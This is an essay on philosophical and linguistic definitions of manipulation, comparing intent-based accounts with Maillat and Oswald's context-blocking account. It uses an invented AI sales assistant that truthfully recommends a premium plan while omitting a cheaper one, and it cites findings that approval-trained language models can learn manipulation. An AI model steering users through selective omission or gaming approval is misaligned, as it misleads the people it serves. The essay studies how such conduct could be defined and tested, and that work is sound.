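# Defining manipulation by intent or by blocked context, and testing AI systems for it

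## Manipulation, persuasion, and what a definition has to settle

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers, linguists and lawyers mostly accept this definition but disagree about what to add to it. They usually add intention. In *Online manipulation*, a survey of the field, the philosophers Jongepier and Klenk (2022) note that writers almost always portray manipulation as intentional. In *Defining Manipulative Discourse*, the linguists Maillat and Oswald (2009) instead define it by what happens to the listener. In their view, a speaker manipulates a listener by holding them to a narrow set of background assumptions and blocking the others, and can do so without meaning to. The choice of definition matters in practice for AI systems because people disagree about whether these systems have intentions, while researchers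 can measure how they affect the people who talk to them.

### Persuasion, coercion and deception

*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024) takes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a passenger warns the driver of an obstacle in the road. The warning influences the driver, and nobody minds. It is a simple case of rational persuasion because the passenger gives a reason that the driver can judge by looking at the road.

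Coercion works by threat or force. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein counts it as coercion when an employer tells a worker that she will lose her job unless she works on Saturdays. Coercion is usually open, because a threat has no effect on someone who has not noticed it.

Under the standard definition that Sunstein gives, deception means intentionally causing other people to hold false beliefs. It need not involve a lie. An airline that advertises a ticket at "just $199" without mentioning the fees that bring the total to $299 has deceived its customers with a true statement about the fare.

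A father wants his adult child to visit. He points out that he raised the child, that it wasn't always much fun, and that he may not live much longer. He threatens nothing and perhaps says nothing false. Sunstein presents this case and at first leaves open whether it is manipulation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, along with nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, among the tactics people ordinarily call manipulation.

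The borders between manipulation and persuasion, coercion or deception are not always clear. In an early account quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She is not convinced that taking it is best. Refusing would be awkward and difficult, though not overwhelmingly so, and she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation and place it between persuasion and coercion. Manipulation also overlaps with deception. Some writers hold that all manipulation involves deception; others treat deception as one form of a broader trickery, which can also work by inducing unwarranted guilt or drawing attention to something unimportant.

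The phrase "neither rational persuasion nor coercion" does not exclude deception, so the airline's advertisement may be manipulative too. The phrase is also too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is neither arguing nor threatening, but it would be odd to accuse her of manipulating the panel. A full definition has to specify which kinds of influence in this category are manipulation.

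### Where to look for it

One way to define manipulation is by the influencer's state of mind. The philosopher Robert Noggle defined it in 1996 as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator who knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Under such definitions the attempt is enough, so a manipulator whose victim sees through him has still manipulated, or at least tried to.

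Maillat and Oswald look at what happens in the person influenced, specifically at context selection, the way a listener adds background assumptions until an utterance makes enough sense. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum also start with the person influenced. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

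The discourse analyst Teun van Dijk wrote in 2006 that manipulators make others believe or do things that serve the manipulator's interests and damage those of the people manipulated. Maillat and Oswald offer a counterexample. A man has a severe illness and a phobia of needles. His friend has heard of a new injected treatment that always relieves the pain and sometimes cures the disease, and gets him to the hospital without telling him what the treatment involves. They count this as manipulation, although it serves the sick man's main interest. One could reply that it still goes against his wish to avoid needles. But if going against any interest is enough, nearly every utterance qualifies, so someone has to decide which interests matter, and the analyst's own politics can influence that choice. The objection seems to me decisive against making harm to the listener a necessary condition,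 though harm is still one reason to care about manipulation.

Many definitions use more than one of these elements. Jason Hanna's combines the intentional use of non-rational means with a bad effect on the target's deliberation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a computer science paper, found that possible notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent and harm, among other things.

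### What a definition is for

People who argue about the definition often want different things from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Maillat and Oswald propose to find out what manipulation is by asking how it works. A definition may therefore have to identify cases, explain the influence, or help assign blame, and doing one of these well does not guarantee doing the others well.

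A list of tactics, for example, can help classify many cases as manipulation or not, without explaining any of them. A theory of how listeners interpret what they hear can explain why a true statement misleads, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from other communication, because listeners use the same procedure to interpret both.

Calling an act manipulative also doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for it. If an interrogator manipulated a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, most people would call this manipulation and also think it justified. Allen Wood argues for keeping the moral verdict out of the definition because, if "manipulative" meant "wrongful", as "murder" means wrongful homicide, calling an act manipulative could not explain what was wrong with it. Sunstein also defines manipulation before judging it.

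Jongepier and Klenk observe that manipulation always seems to be a ground for blame or praise, and that people usually reserve both for beings that can form intentions. This supports the view that only such beings can manipulate. But it assumes that anything that manipulates must be open to blame, and one might well drop that assumption for machines. An engineer deciding whether to retrain a model needs to find the bad replies and understand where they come from, which she can do without blaming the model.

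### Testing a definition by counterexample

The usual method is to propose necessary and sufficient conditions for manipulation, then look for counterexamples. A definition is too broad if it includes a case that is plainly not manipulation, and too narrow if it excludes one that plainly is.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence looks too narrow, because a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, yet nagging is a standard example of manipulation. In Radim Belohrad's version, the secrecy is in the motive instead of the influence, and manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. This also excludes the teenager, because the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence, hidden or not, includes nagging but is too broad, because it also includes the smart clothes at the interview and a graphic warning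 on a cigarette packet that tells the smoker nothing new.

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a case from Moti Gorin. James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies. He knows that Jacques believes in God and thinks life without God would not be worth living. So James gives him rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques follows them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. James relied on Jacques's reasoning at every step. If this is manipulation, any definition that requires manipulation to bypass or damage a person's reason is wrong.

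A counterexample to a definition of manipulation is only as strong as the judgement that the case is or isn't manipulation. A defender can always keep the definition and deny that the awkward case is manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk also ask whose judgements these are, since the intuitions of philosophers in rich Western countries may not be widely shared. Some writers think no exact definition can succeed. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is either necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats manipulation as a matter of how closely something resembles clear examples, with no sharp boundary. If they are right, critics will find a counterexample to any definition, and it makes more sense to ask how manipulative an influence is.

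### From a definition to a test

Even if philosophers agreed on a definition of manipulation that had no counterexamples, an evaluator with ten thousand chatbot replies would still not know which to flag.

Neither a motive nor an assumption that the reader never thought of appears in a transcript, so an evaluator has to pick an observable stand-in, such as a turn of phrase, a pattern across many conversations, or a change in what people choose. Even concealment takes several forms. Maillat and Oswald point out that a speaker may conceal the overall aim, the purpose of a loaded "us" and "them", an effort to build up trust, or a bad move in an argument. A test that detects one of these may miss the rest.

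She would also need a threshold, because pressure and concealment come in degrees and every recommendation leaves something out. The right threshold depends partly on the consequences of crossing it. A company that sends doubtful replies to a human reviewer can set a lower threshold than a regulator who imposes fines.

A test can err by flagging a harmless reply, which is a false alarm, or by passing a manipulative one, which is a miss. A definition that is too broad produces false alarms and one that is too narrow produces misses, but even a correct definition can lead to both if the test uses a poor stand-in for it. To measure how often each error occurs, the evaluator has to run the test on cases already labelled as manipulative or harmless. Labelling raises the same dispute over definitions, because the labellers need a view about what manipulation is.

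The rates mean little without some idea of how common manipulation is. A test might catch 90 per cent of manipulative replies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones. If one reply in a hundred is manipulative, then among 10,000 replies the test would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 15 per cent of its 585 flags would be correct. Such low frequencies are plausible. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about training language models to win a thumbs-up from users, Carroll (2024) reported that the approval score rose and that manipulative behaviour emerged, but very rarely.

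### The phone-plan case

An invented example illustrates the disagreement between the definitions. A phone company runs an AI assistant on its website. A user writes that she makes calls, sends messages and uses very little data, and asks which plan to take. The assistant recommends the premium plan. Everything in the reply is true, including that the premium plan would cover her needs. The reply doesn't mention the company's basic plan, which costs less and would also meet her needs. She takes the premium plan.

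Human sellers do similar things. In one of Sunstein's cases, a real estate company gets prospective tenants to focus on the monthly price, which distracts them from the very high costs of electricity, water and repairs. We can at least ask what the company's staff were trying to do. In the phone-plan case, nobody told the assistant to keep quiet about the basic plan, and an identical reply could have come about in any of the following ways.

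In the sales version, the company trained the model with a reward for every premium plan sold. A reward is a numerical score that training pushes the model to increase. Replies that mentioned the basic plan led to fewer premium sales, so they scored lower and became rarer.

In the brevity version, training rewarded short answers. Mentioning a second plan takes a second sentence, so training removed that sentence. It would also have removed a sentence about a more expensive plan.

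In the copying version, the model learned to continue text, and no reward shaped its reply. Its training data contained a lot of sales copy for phone plans. That copy praises the premium plan and passes over the basic one, and the model reproduces the pattern.

The user reads the same words and pays the same bill in all three versions. A definition based only on her or only on the outcome must therefore classify the three replies alike. A definition based on the influencer can distinguish them, provided a model has something that counts as an intention.

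We can describe how the histories differ without settling that question. Cardiff University's post distinguishes intended influence from influence that is only non-accidental. YouTube's recommender system keeps people watching because its designers built it to maximise engagement, and that function explains its influence without assuming that the software intends anything. Likewise, the omission in the sales version is there because of its effect on buyers. In the brevity version, that effect plays no part in explaining the omission. In the copying version, any purpose behind the omission belonged to the people who wrote the advertisements.

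## Defining manipulation by the manipulator's intent

Philosophers who define manipulation by intent disagree about how much the manipulator has to intend. Robert Noggle requires the most, that the manipulator intend the other person to go wrong in some way. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum require an intention to influence someone through a weakness, in a way that the person doesn't notice. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator want a result and be reckless about the means.

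### Noggle: intending a mistake

Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting, and says that a manipulator moves a lever away from that setting. A belief should be true and relevant to the situation. A desire should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do. An emotion should be appropriate, which for Noggle means that it draws her attention to what matters most. Attention can also be misplaced, as when someone dwells on a minor point and neglects a more important one.

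Someone has to decide what the ideal settings are. Noggle doubts that there is an objective standard for emotions, since reasonable people disagree about whether an event calls for anger or mere annoyance. He also rejects the target's own standard, because an influencer who didn't know it could never tell whether she was manipulating. That leaves the influencer's standard. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, restates the definition formally. Split into its parts, it holds that a person A manipulates another person R if and only if:

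1. A intentionally influences R's beliefs, desires or emotions;
2. A does so in such a way that they conform less closely to certain norms than they otherwise would;
3. those norms are the ones that A, at the time, thinks should apply to R.

Lying is similar, in that whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who repeats a falsehood she thinks is true is mistaken but isn't lying.

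Under this definition, a sincere influencer never manipulates, however bad her views, and Noggle accepts this. He holds that a racist who stirs up racial fears he considers appropriate isn't manipulating anyone, even if the racist is to blame for holding such views. He says the same of a child who sulks to get attention she believes she deserves. Werner objects with the case of Egon, who thinks the ideal state of other people is whatever serves Egon. Egon deceives people and plays on their feelings, but he never moves them away from what he considers ideal for them. The definition therefore implies that he never manipulates, although psychologists routinely describe people with such traits as manipulative.

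Werner's other example is harder to dismiss than Egon, who could be set aside as a clinical case. A racist school principal speaks to a student in a condescending voice to make her too frightened to think clearly, and he sincerely believes that she ought to submit to people like him. Under Noggle's definition, he is not manipulating her either. Jason Hanna avoids this result by using an objective standard, which he then has to defend. Some limit on what can count as a belief about another person's good seems necessary, but Werner argues that Noggle cannot add one while still defining manipulation without regard to whether the influencer's beliefs are valid.

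Another objection is that manipulation can work through pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. This looks like manipulation, but Mark isn't trying to give her a false belief or an inappropriate emotion.

Noggle answered this in 2020 by proposing that manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake, and he developed the idea in a 2025 book as the Mistake Account. The mistake can be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as before, or it can be akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Carola's mistake is akrasia, because she gives in even though she thinks that she should refuse the lunch. The revised conditions are that A tries to influence R and intends the influence to work by getting R to make either kind of mistake.

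This brings trickery and pressure under one definition, provided that people who give in to pressure are acting against their better judgement, which they may not be. Carola might conclude that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. The patient in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, who takes a drug to stay on good terms with her physician, might also think the relationship is worth taking the drug for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Noggle's claim about akrasia will convince people, and cites criticism in Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book.

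*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and uses Noggle's phrase "faulty mental state" for the result.

### Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: covert exploitation

In two 2019 papers on online manipulation, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum drop the requirement that the target go wrong by anyone's standard. On their account, an influence on someone's decision is manipulative when:

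1. the influencer exerts it intentionally;
2. it is hidden, so that the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it;
3. it works by exploiting a vulnerability in the way the person makes decisions, such as a bias, a fear or a gap in her knowledge.

These conditions suit influences that people don't notice. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who picks the first wording to steer a patient has told her the truth and left her with a true belief. To call this manipulation, Noggle would have to argue that her hope is out of proportion. Susser and his co-authors can point to the effect of the wording, which she doesn't notice. Their account also helps to explain why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy. If autonomy requires us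 to reflect critically on what moves us, we can't exercise it over influences we don't notice.

Open pressure is a problem for them, as it was for Noggle in 1996. Werner reports that they accept that open influence isn't manipulation and classify it as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Mark's threat could pass for coercion. The father who reminds his child that he may not live much longer is harder to classify. He doesn't threaten anything, and calling his guilt trip persuasion by bad reasons excludes one of the most familiar examples of manipulation.

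The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation more loosely, as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This definition keeps the aim and the lack of awareness but leaves out the vulnerability.

### Baron: an aim and recklessness

Baron's 2014 chapter has "mens rea" in its title, the lawyers' term for a guilty state of mind. She argues that a person can manipulate if:

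1. she aims to get someone else to do what she wants;
2. she is reckless in the way she goes about it.

In criminal law, a reckless person knows of a risk and takes it anyway. For example, a driver might speed past a school knowing he could hit a child, without intending to. Similarly, a reckless influencer knows she might mislead people and goes ahead anyway, even though misleading them isn't her aim.

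Baron adds that the manipulator need not be aware of her own aim. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a supporting example from Kate Manne. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. She doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but that is plausibly why she gives the presents. Anyone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates. Her case is also in some tension with recklessness in the legal sense, which involves noticing a risk.

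Baron's conditions are broad enough to include a robber who waves a loaded gun about, because he has an aim and is reckless in pursuing it. They therefore work better when added to the idea that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion than when used instead of it. Klenk's condition is broader still and requires only that the influencer is careless about whether the influence shows people reasons for doing what the influencer wants.

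### The same sale under each definition

A human version of the phone-plan case shows where the definitions differ. A customer asks a seller in a phone shop for advice. Like the assistant, the seller truthfully recommends the premium plan and leaves out the basic one, and the customer takes his advice.

The seller could be calculating, indifferent or convinced. A calculating seller knows that the basic plan would suit the customer and keeps quiet about it so that she won't think of it. An indifferent seller wants his commission and recommends the premium plan to everyone, though he knows that some customers don't need it and doesn't bother to find out which. A convinced seller believes, after years in the shop, that customers always use more data than they expect and regret buying the basic plan.

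| Does he manipulate her? | Noggle | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Baron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating seller | Yes | Yes, if she could not easily notice | Yes |
| Indifferent seller | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Convinced seller | No | No | No, unless he ignored signs that he was wrong |

The calculating seller wants the customer to overlook something that he himself considers relevant, which is enough to count as manipulation on Noggle's account. He also exploits her trust and her ignorance of the shop's range. Whether his influence is hidden, as Susser and his co-authors require, depends on the shop. If a price list hangs on the wall behind him, she could easily discover what he has left out, and they might have to conclude that he isn't manipulating her.

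The indifferent seller is a hard case because he would be just as happy if the customer bought the premium plan for excellent reasons. Klenk points out that Noggle's 1996 definition leaves open whether a manipulator must aim at a faulty state of mind as such, or only at a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty. The indifferent seller does at most the latter. It is also unclear whether he exploits the customer, because he profits from her ignorance without having planned to use it.

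Baron's verdict on the indifferent seller seems the best of the three. A customer who later found out about the basic plan would have much the same complaint against him as against the calculating seller. She had asked him for advice, so "I never thought about whether you needed it" is a poor defence.

### Why require an intention at all

Without a requirement of intent, manipulation would be nearly impossible to avoid. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. Each choice influences people in ways that have little to do with reasons. According to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), philosophers and lawyers often appeal to intention because it separates purposeful influence from accidental outcomes.

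In an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, a surgeon who chooses her wording to steer a patient differs from one who says whatever comes to mind first. The contrast shows that a definition has to exclude accidents, but not that only an intention to mislead can exclude them, since Baron's recklessness condition excludes most of them too.

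Maillat and Oswald define manipulation by its effect on the listener. But even they initially find the idea of accidental manipulation hard to defend, partly because a speaker can hardly conceal something she doesn't know about.

Intention also helps to explain why we blame manipulators. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. She objects to this attitude towards the other person, which can be present even when the outcome is good. But we may excuse someone and still call their behaviour manipulative. People sometimes describe small children's behaviour this way before the children are capable of complicated intentions, and psychiatric nurses describe some patients with personality disorders as manipulative by habit. The argument from blame therefore gives more support to requiring an intention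 before we blame someone than to requiring one before we call the behaviour manipulative.

Failed attempts make a better case for defining manipulation by intent. Suppose the customer already knows about the basic plan and asks for it. The calculating seller has changed neither her beliefs nor her choice, yet she has good reason not to trust him next time. Noggle's 1996 definition covers him because it requires only an attempt. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers attempts to influence someone by deception or by playing on a "supposed weakness", which may exist only in the manipulator's imagination. A definition based on effects can cover such cases only by referring to what the speaker was trying to bring about, which reintroduces intent.

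### Whose interests manipulation serves

Some linguists add a condition about who benefits. Van Dijk's manipulator gains at the expense of the person manipulated. In Louis de Saussure's weaker definition, from 2005, the speaker withholds relevant information, or supplies correct information, so that the listener will act in the speaker's favour without realising it. This closely fits the calculating seller, because it covers true statements and omissions and doesn't require the customer to lose anything.

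Maillat and Oswald use their example of the man with a needle phobia to argue against van Dijk. They think the friend's goal is to improve the man's health, and the unwelcome injection is incidental to that goal.

Whether the example also refutes Saussure depends on what counts as an interest. Maillat and Oswald define an interest as a goal that a person might reasonably be taken to want to achieve. The friend wants the sick man to recover, so by that definition the trick serves the friend's interests. But so does anything else he does on purpose, so requiring manipulators to serve their own interests adds nothing to requiring them to have an aim. If "interests" means selfish gain, the requirement does add something, but the friend is a counterexample because he gains nothing for himself.

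In Anne Barnhill's softer version, manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or in the context probably, not in their self-interest. Keeping a patient ignorant of his treatment is typically bad for him, even if it helps this man, so her definition can cover the friend's case. But applying it requires deciding what type of influence a case belongs to before asking what is typical of that type.

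The needle case is also awkward for intent-based accounts. If the friend thinks the phobia is irrational and should play no part in a decision about a serious illness, then by his own standard he improves the man's thinking by keeping him from thinking about needles. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, he hasn't manipulated the man. If the friend thinks patients ought to know what a treatment involves, he has manipulated him. It seems wrong for the answer to depend on the friend's opinion of phobias. Baron would ask how carefully the friend acted, including whether he considered what would happen when the man saw the needle, so a thoughtful friend might pass her test.

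Klenk raises a similar problem using the example of a school cafeteria. The manager knows that people take more of the food in certain places, and he puts the healthy food there because he wants the pupils to eat well. He doesn't want them to reason badly about lunch, and if they do, that is at most a side effect. A defender of Noggle can reply that someone who chooses a method because of how it works intends it to work that way. This reply is convincing if the manager chose the arrangement because it influences pupils who aren't thinking about what they take, but less convincing if he knows only that the arrangement works.

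### Intending to distract

Maillat and Oswald also object that intent-based accounts have trouble with pure distraction. Sometimes a speaker wants only to keep the listener away from relevant information. She has no particular belief to convey, so the listener could not identify a manipulative message even in principle.

The objection succeeds against definitions that require the manipulator to instil something. The calculating seller may cause no false belief, since the customer thinks that the premium plan will cover her needs, and it will. If she also concludes that it is the cheapest plan that would do so, he has deceived her as well. But a person can also intend to prevent a belief. Maillat and Oswald themselves attribute a purpose to the manipulator when they describe a speaker who states one truth so as to hide another. They also report Herman Parret's 1978 list of things that manipulators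 can do without lying: get someone to give up a legitimate belief, strengthen a problematic one, or keep a legitimate one from forming.

Noggle's account can accommodate all of these cases. Werner remarks that a manipulator may sometimes hold a lever steady instead of moving it, and Noggle's norms for attention apply to someone who is looking at the wrong thing. Neither Baron nor Susser and his co-authors require the manipulator to instill a belief. Distraction therefore fails as an objection to intent-based definitions in general.

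The reply depends on a comparison. In Werner's wording, the target's attitudes end up further from the ideal than they *otherwise* would have been, and "otherwise" can be read in more than one way. Suppose the customer would have read the price list and found the basic plan if the seller had said nothing. His recommendation then kept her from finding it. Now suppose the shop has no price list and she would never have heard of the basic plan. His omission leaves her as ignorant as she was, so she is worse off only compared with a customer who got a fuller answer.

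To use that second comparison, we need to know how full an answer he should have given. That depends on what a seller owes a customer who asks for advice, which his intentions don't settle. He probably owes her more than a rival bidder would at an auction. Patricia Greenspan similarly thinks that immoral manipulation is wrong because the manipulator breaks the terms on which the two people deal with each other, and friends, for example, have different terms from business rivals.

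### Proving intent

Manipulators seldom announce that they are manipulating someone. Maillat and Oswald observe that "let me persuade you to come to the cinema" is normal to say, while the same sentence with "manipulate" works only as a joke. Asking manipulators afterwards is not much more reliable, since they have reason to deny it. Even an honest answer may be wrong if Baron and Manne are right. Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

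An observer therefore has to infer the intention from what the person does, usually on more than one occasion. If the seller discusses the basic plan with customers who have already seen it on the website but leaves it out with everyone else, it is hard to believe that he forgets. If he starts mentioning it to everyone in the month when both plans begin to pay the same commission, that is further evidence that he left it out on purpose. Formal definitions of intent for machines build on comparisons like these, which a single conversation doesn't provide.

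Motives are also mixed. The seller may want the commission and sincerely like the premium plan. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver allowed for this in 1992 by asking whether the influencer's *primary* intent is still to convince the other person in good faith. That helps when one motive clearly dominates. But suppose either motive alone would have led the seller to recommend the plan. Removing either one would not change his behaviour, so a test that removes one motive at a time will not show which is primary.

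Organisations make the problem worse by dividing up the work. Cardiff University gives the example of the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. Harry Brignull has described how companies can automate the test, so that software picks and deploys the more effective version. A designer who wanted only a "good" website may end up with a dark pattern, a design that gets results by exploiting its users.

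Suppose the phone company has two versions of its page. One lists both plans side by side, and the other puts the basic plan behind a link. The second version sells more premium plans, so the software shows it to everyone. The designer thought both layouts were reasonable, the manager asked for higher sales, and the lawyer checked that every sentence was true. None of them intended customers to overlook the basic plan.

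In Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by online systems that maximise users' engagement is an emergent phenomenon. They consider it closer to collective action than to anything an individual intends, openly or otherwise.

Someone who defines manipulation by intent could consistently deny that the phone company manipulates anyone, but its customers are in the same position as those of the calculating seller. She could instead look for the moment when someone forms an intention. If the manager reads the test results, realises that the second layout wins because people miss the basic plan, and keeps that layout for that reason, then the manager intends them to miss the plan. Emails and test reports may prove this, and they are often better evidence than anyone could get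 about a lone seller's intent.

Baron's definition applies sooner. A manager who knows that such tests tend to favour misleading pages, and orders one without setting any limits, meets its conditions because she has an aim and is reckless about the means. If she doesn't know, she is only careless, and the definition doesn't cover her. A company could therefore stay outside all three definitions by dividing the work so that nobody who sees the layout also learns why it sells.

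## Defining manipulation by blocking the listener's choice of context

The phone company's customers overlook the basic plan whether or not anyone at the company meant them to. Maillat and Oswald define manipulation by what happens to people like these customers. To explain how a true statement can mislead someone, they use relevance theory, an account of how people understand one another that Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson introduced in 1986.

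### How a listener builds a context

A speaker's meaning is rarely clear from the words alone. In *Deceptive and uncooperative verbal communication*, Oswald, Maillat and de Saussure give the example of someone who asks where Brian is and is told that his car is in front of his house. The reply mentions only the car's location, but the listener concludes that Brian is at home because she adds her own assumption that people are usually in when their cars are outside.

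Sperber and Wilson call the assumptions that a listener adds in this way the context. It is in her head, not in the room, and she builds it as she listens. She believes far too many things to use them all, so she has to select. She goes about it in steps:

1. She starts with the assumptions that take the least effort to reach, such as what she can see around her and what the speaker has just told her.
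2. She combines them with the utterance and draws conclusions. A conclusion is useful if it gives her a new belief, strengthens one that she already had, or makes her drop one.
3. If the conclusions are worth the effort so far, she stops and takes them to be what the speaker meant.
4. If they are not, she adds the next easiest assumptions and tries again.

In Sperber and Wilson's theory, an interpretation is more relevant the more useful its conclusions are and the less effort it takes. The listener presumes that the speaker chose words worth her attention, and she stops at the first interpretation that bears this out, without comparing every possible one. She takes the utterance's relevance for granted and varies the context until she finds a relevant interpretation, rather than fixing the context first and then judging whether the utterance is relevant to it.

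The steps produce a series of growing sets, C₁ ⊂ C₂ ⊂ C₃ and so on, each adding assumptions that are harder to reach than those before. If the listener stops at C₂, the assumptions added in C₃ don't affect how she interprets the utterance, even if she firmly believes them.

Suppose the customer in the phone shop asks which plan to take, and the seller replies that the premium plan would cover everything she does. To make sense of his reply, she only needs to assume that he knows the plans and that people who give advice recommend something suitable. She concludes that she should take the premium plan, and since that answers her question, she stops thinking about it. She also believes, like most people, that sellers often earn more on expensive products. This belief might have prompted her to ask about cheaper plans, but she stopped before considering it.

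The procedure is quick and usually works, but people trust it more than they should. Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto describe people as "cognitive optimists", who assume that their spontaneous thinking is reliable and don't recheck the results.

### The two-part definition

According to Maillat and Oswald, a manipulated listener follows exactly the same procedure as anyone else. The difference is that something has limited the assumptions she reaches before she stops. Their 2009 definition has two parts:

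1. A constraint makes the listener interpret a target utterance U within a limited context C.
2. The constraint also keeps her from reaching an alternative context C′, in which U might have conflicted with other things she believes.

*Constraining context*, a 2011 chapter by Maillat and Oswald, keeps both parts, the constraint and the target utterance. They can be separate remarks, or a single sentence can serve as both. The target utterance is often harmless in itself, so an analyst who checks it for falsehoods may find nothing wrong.

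In *Repetition as a Context Selection Constraint*, Ozols, Maillat and Oswald (2016) reword the definition in terms of timing: the constraint ensures that the listener arrives at an interpretation before she reaches a known set of assumptions that contradicts it. Blocking therefore only requires that she stop before reaching those assumptions. She still has them, and a friend's question could still bring them to mind.

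In *It Is Easy to Miss Something You Are Not Looking For*, Oswald lists the kinds of information that a deceptive speaker has to keep the listener from noticing: contradictions within the message, conflicts between the message and what the listener believes or values, other facts that count against it, and reasons to doubt the speaker's goodwill or competence. In the phone shop, the basic plan is a fact that counts against the recommendation, and the seller's commission is a reason to doubt his goodwill.

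### Making assumptions easier to reach or harder to doubt

The listener weighs usefulness against effort, so Maillat and Oswald predict that a speaker can influence her selection by making the favourable assumptions easier to reach or making them seem stronger, meaning more certainly true. Oswald adds that a speaker can also make the critical information harder to reach or make it seem weaker.

Grammar can make information harder to reach. Oswald and colleagues cite the linguist Tony Trew's example of a newspaper that reported the fatal shooting of eleven Africans in a passive sentence, which allowed it to leave out the police, who had shot them. Readers know that someone must have fired, but the sentence gives them no reason to ask who.

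An expert can make assumptions seem stronger. In 2008, journalists presented evidence that the Pentagon had been briefing the military analysts who appeared on American television as independent experts. Viewers tend to give an expert's claims more weight than other people's. Maillat and Oswald argue that when viewers later heard about American casualties in Iraq or the treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo, the analysts' claims were among the first assumptions they used to interpret the news.

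Even attraction can work this way. The linguistics paper *The Argument and the Honey Pot* applies the model to seduction through the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality, such as good looks, has others, such as competence. A listener who finds the speaker attractive then finds the speaker's arguments stronger.

### The Moses illusion

Much of the experimental support comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported the original experiment in 1981. According to Maillat and Oswald, up to two thirds of participants missed the error, while the 2011 chapter gives the figure as more than two thirds. People noticed the error more often when the question named Nixon, Abraham or Joshua instead of Moses.

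Nicholas Allott and Paula Rubio Fernández explain the illusion by shallow processing. On their view, the name "Moses" makes people think of a biblical figure, but not of the particular man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. That is enough to make sense of the question, so they think no further about who Moses was. Maillat and Oswald add that the task encourages this. Someone who has to answer a question, perhaps taking it as a test of general knowledge, looks for the answer and doesn't check the wording. Maillat and Oswald treat the Moses question as a small case of manipulation in their sense, in which the constraint and the target utterance are the same sentence.

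Oswald and colleagues discuss a riddle that works in a similar way. Someone asks whether you find it frightening that next New Year's Eve falls on Friday the 13th. Everybody knows that New Year's Eve is on the 31st, but people can miss the contradiction while they are thinking about how superstitious they are.

These examples make it plausible that people can fail to use what they know, even when nobody has lied to them or hidden anything. A warning may not prevent this. Maillat and Oswald cite an experiment by Stephen Barton and Anthony Sanford in which readers could miss an anomaly in a simple story even after being told that the text contained anomalies.

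It is less clear that blocking is the cause. "A biblical figure" describes Abraham and Joshua just as well as Moses, yet people catch those substitutions more often. The task is also the same whichever name appears in the question, so it can't explain the difference either. Maillat and Oswald note in a footnote that Moses and Noah have more in common, since both are old men with a great responsibility and a connection with water, but say they have no evidence that this plays a role.

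The title of a 1991 paper by Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit lists three other explanations: imperfect encoding, retrieval or match. People may not properly take in the name, may fail to recall who Moses was, or may recall this but compare it too loosely with the question. A failure of recall fits Maillat and Oswald's definition well, but a loose comparison doesn't, because the person has reached the right information and used it poorly.

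Some participants also report that they noticed the mistake and answered "two" anyway. They had reached the supposedly blocked assumption and reasonably decided to answer the question the experimenter seemed to be asking. So more people say "two" than miss the error.

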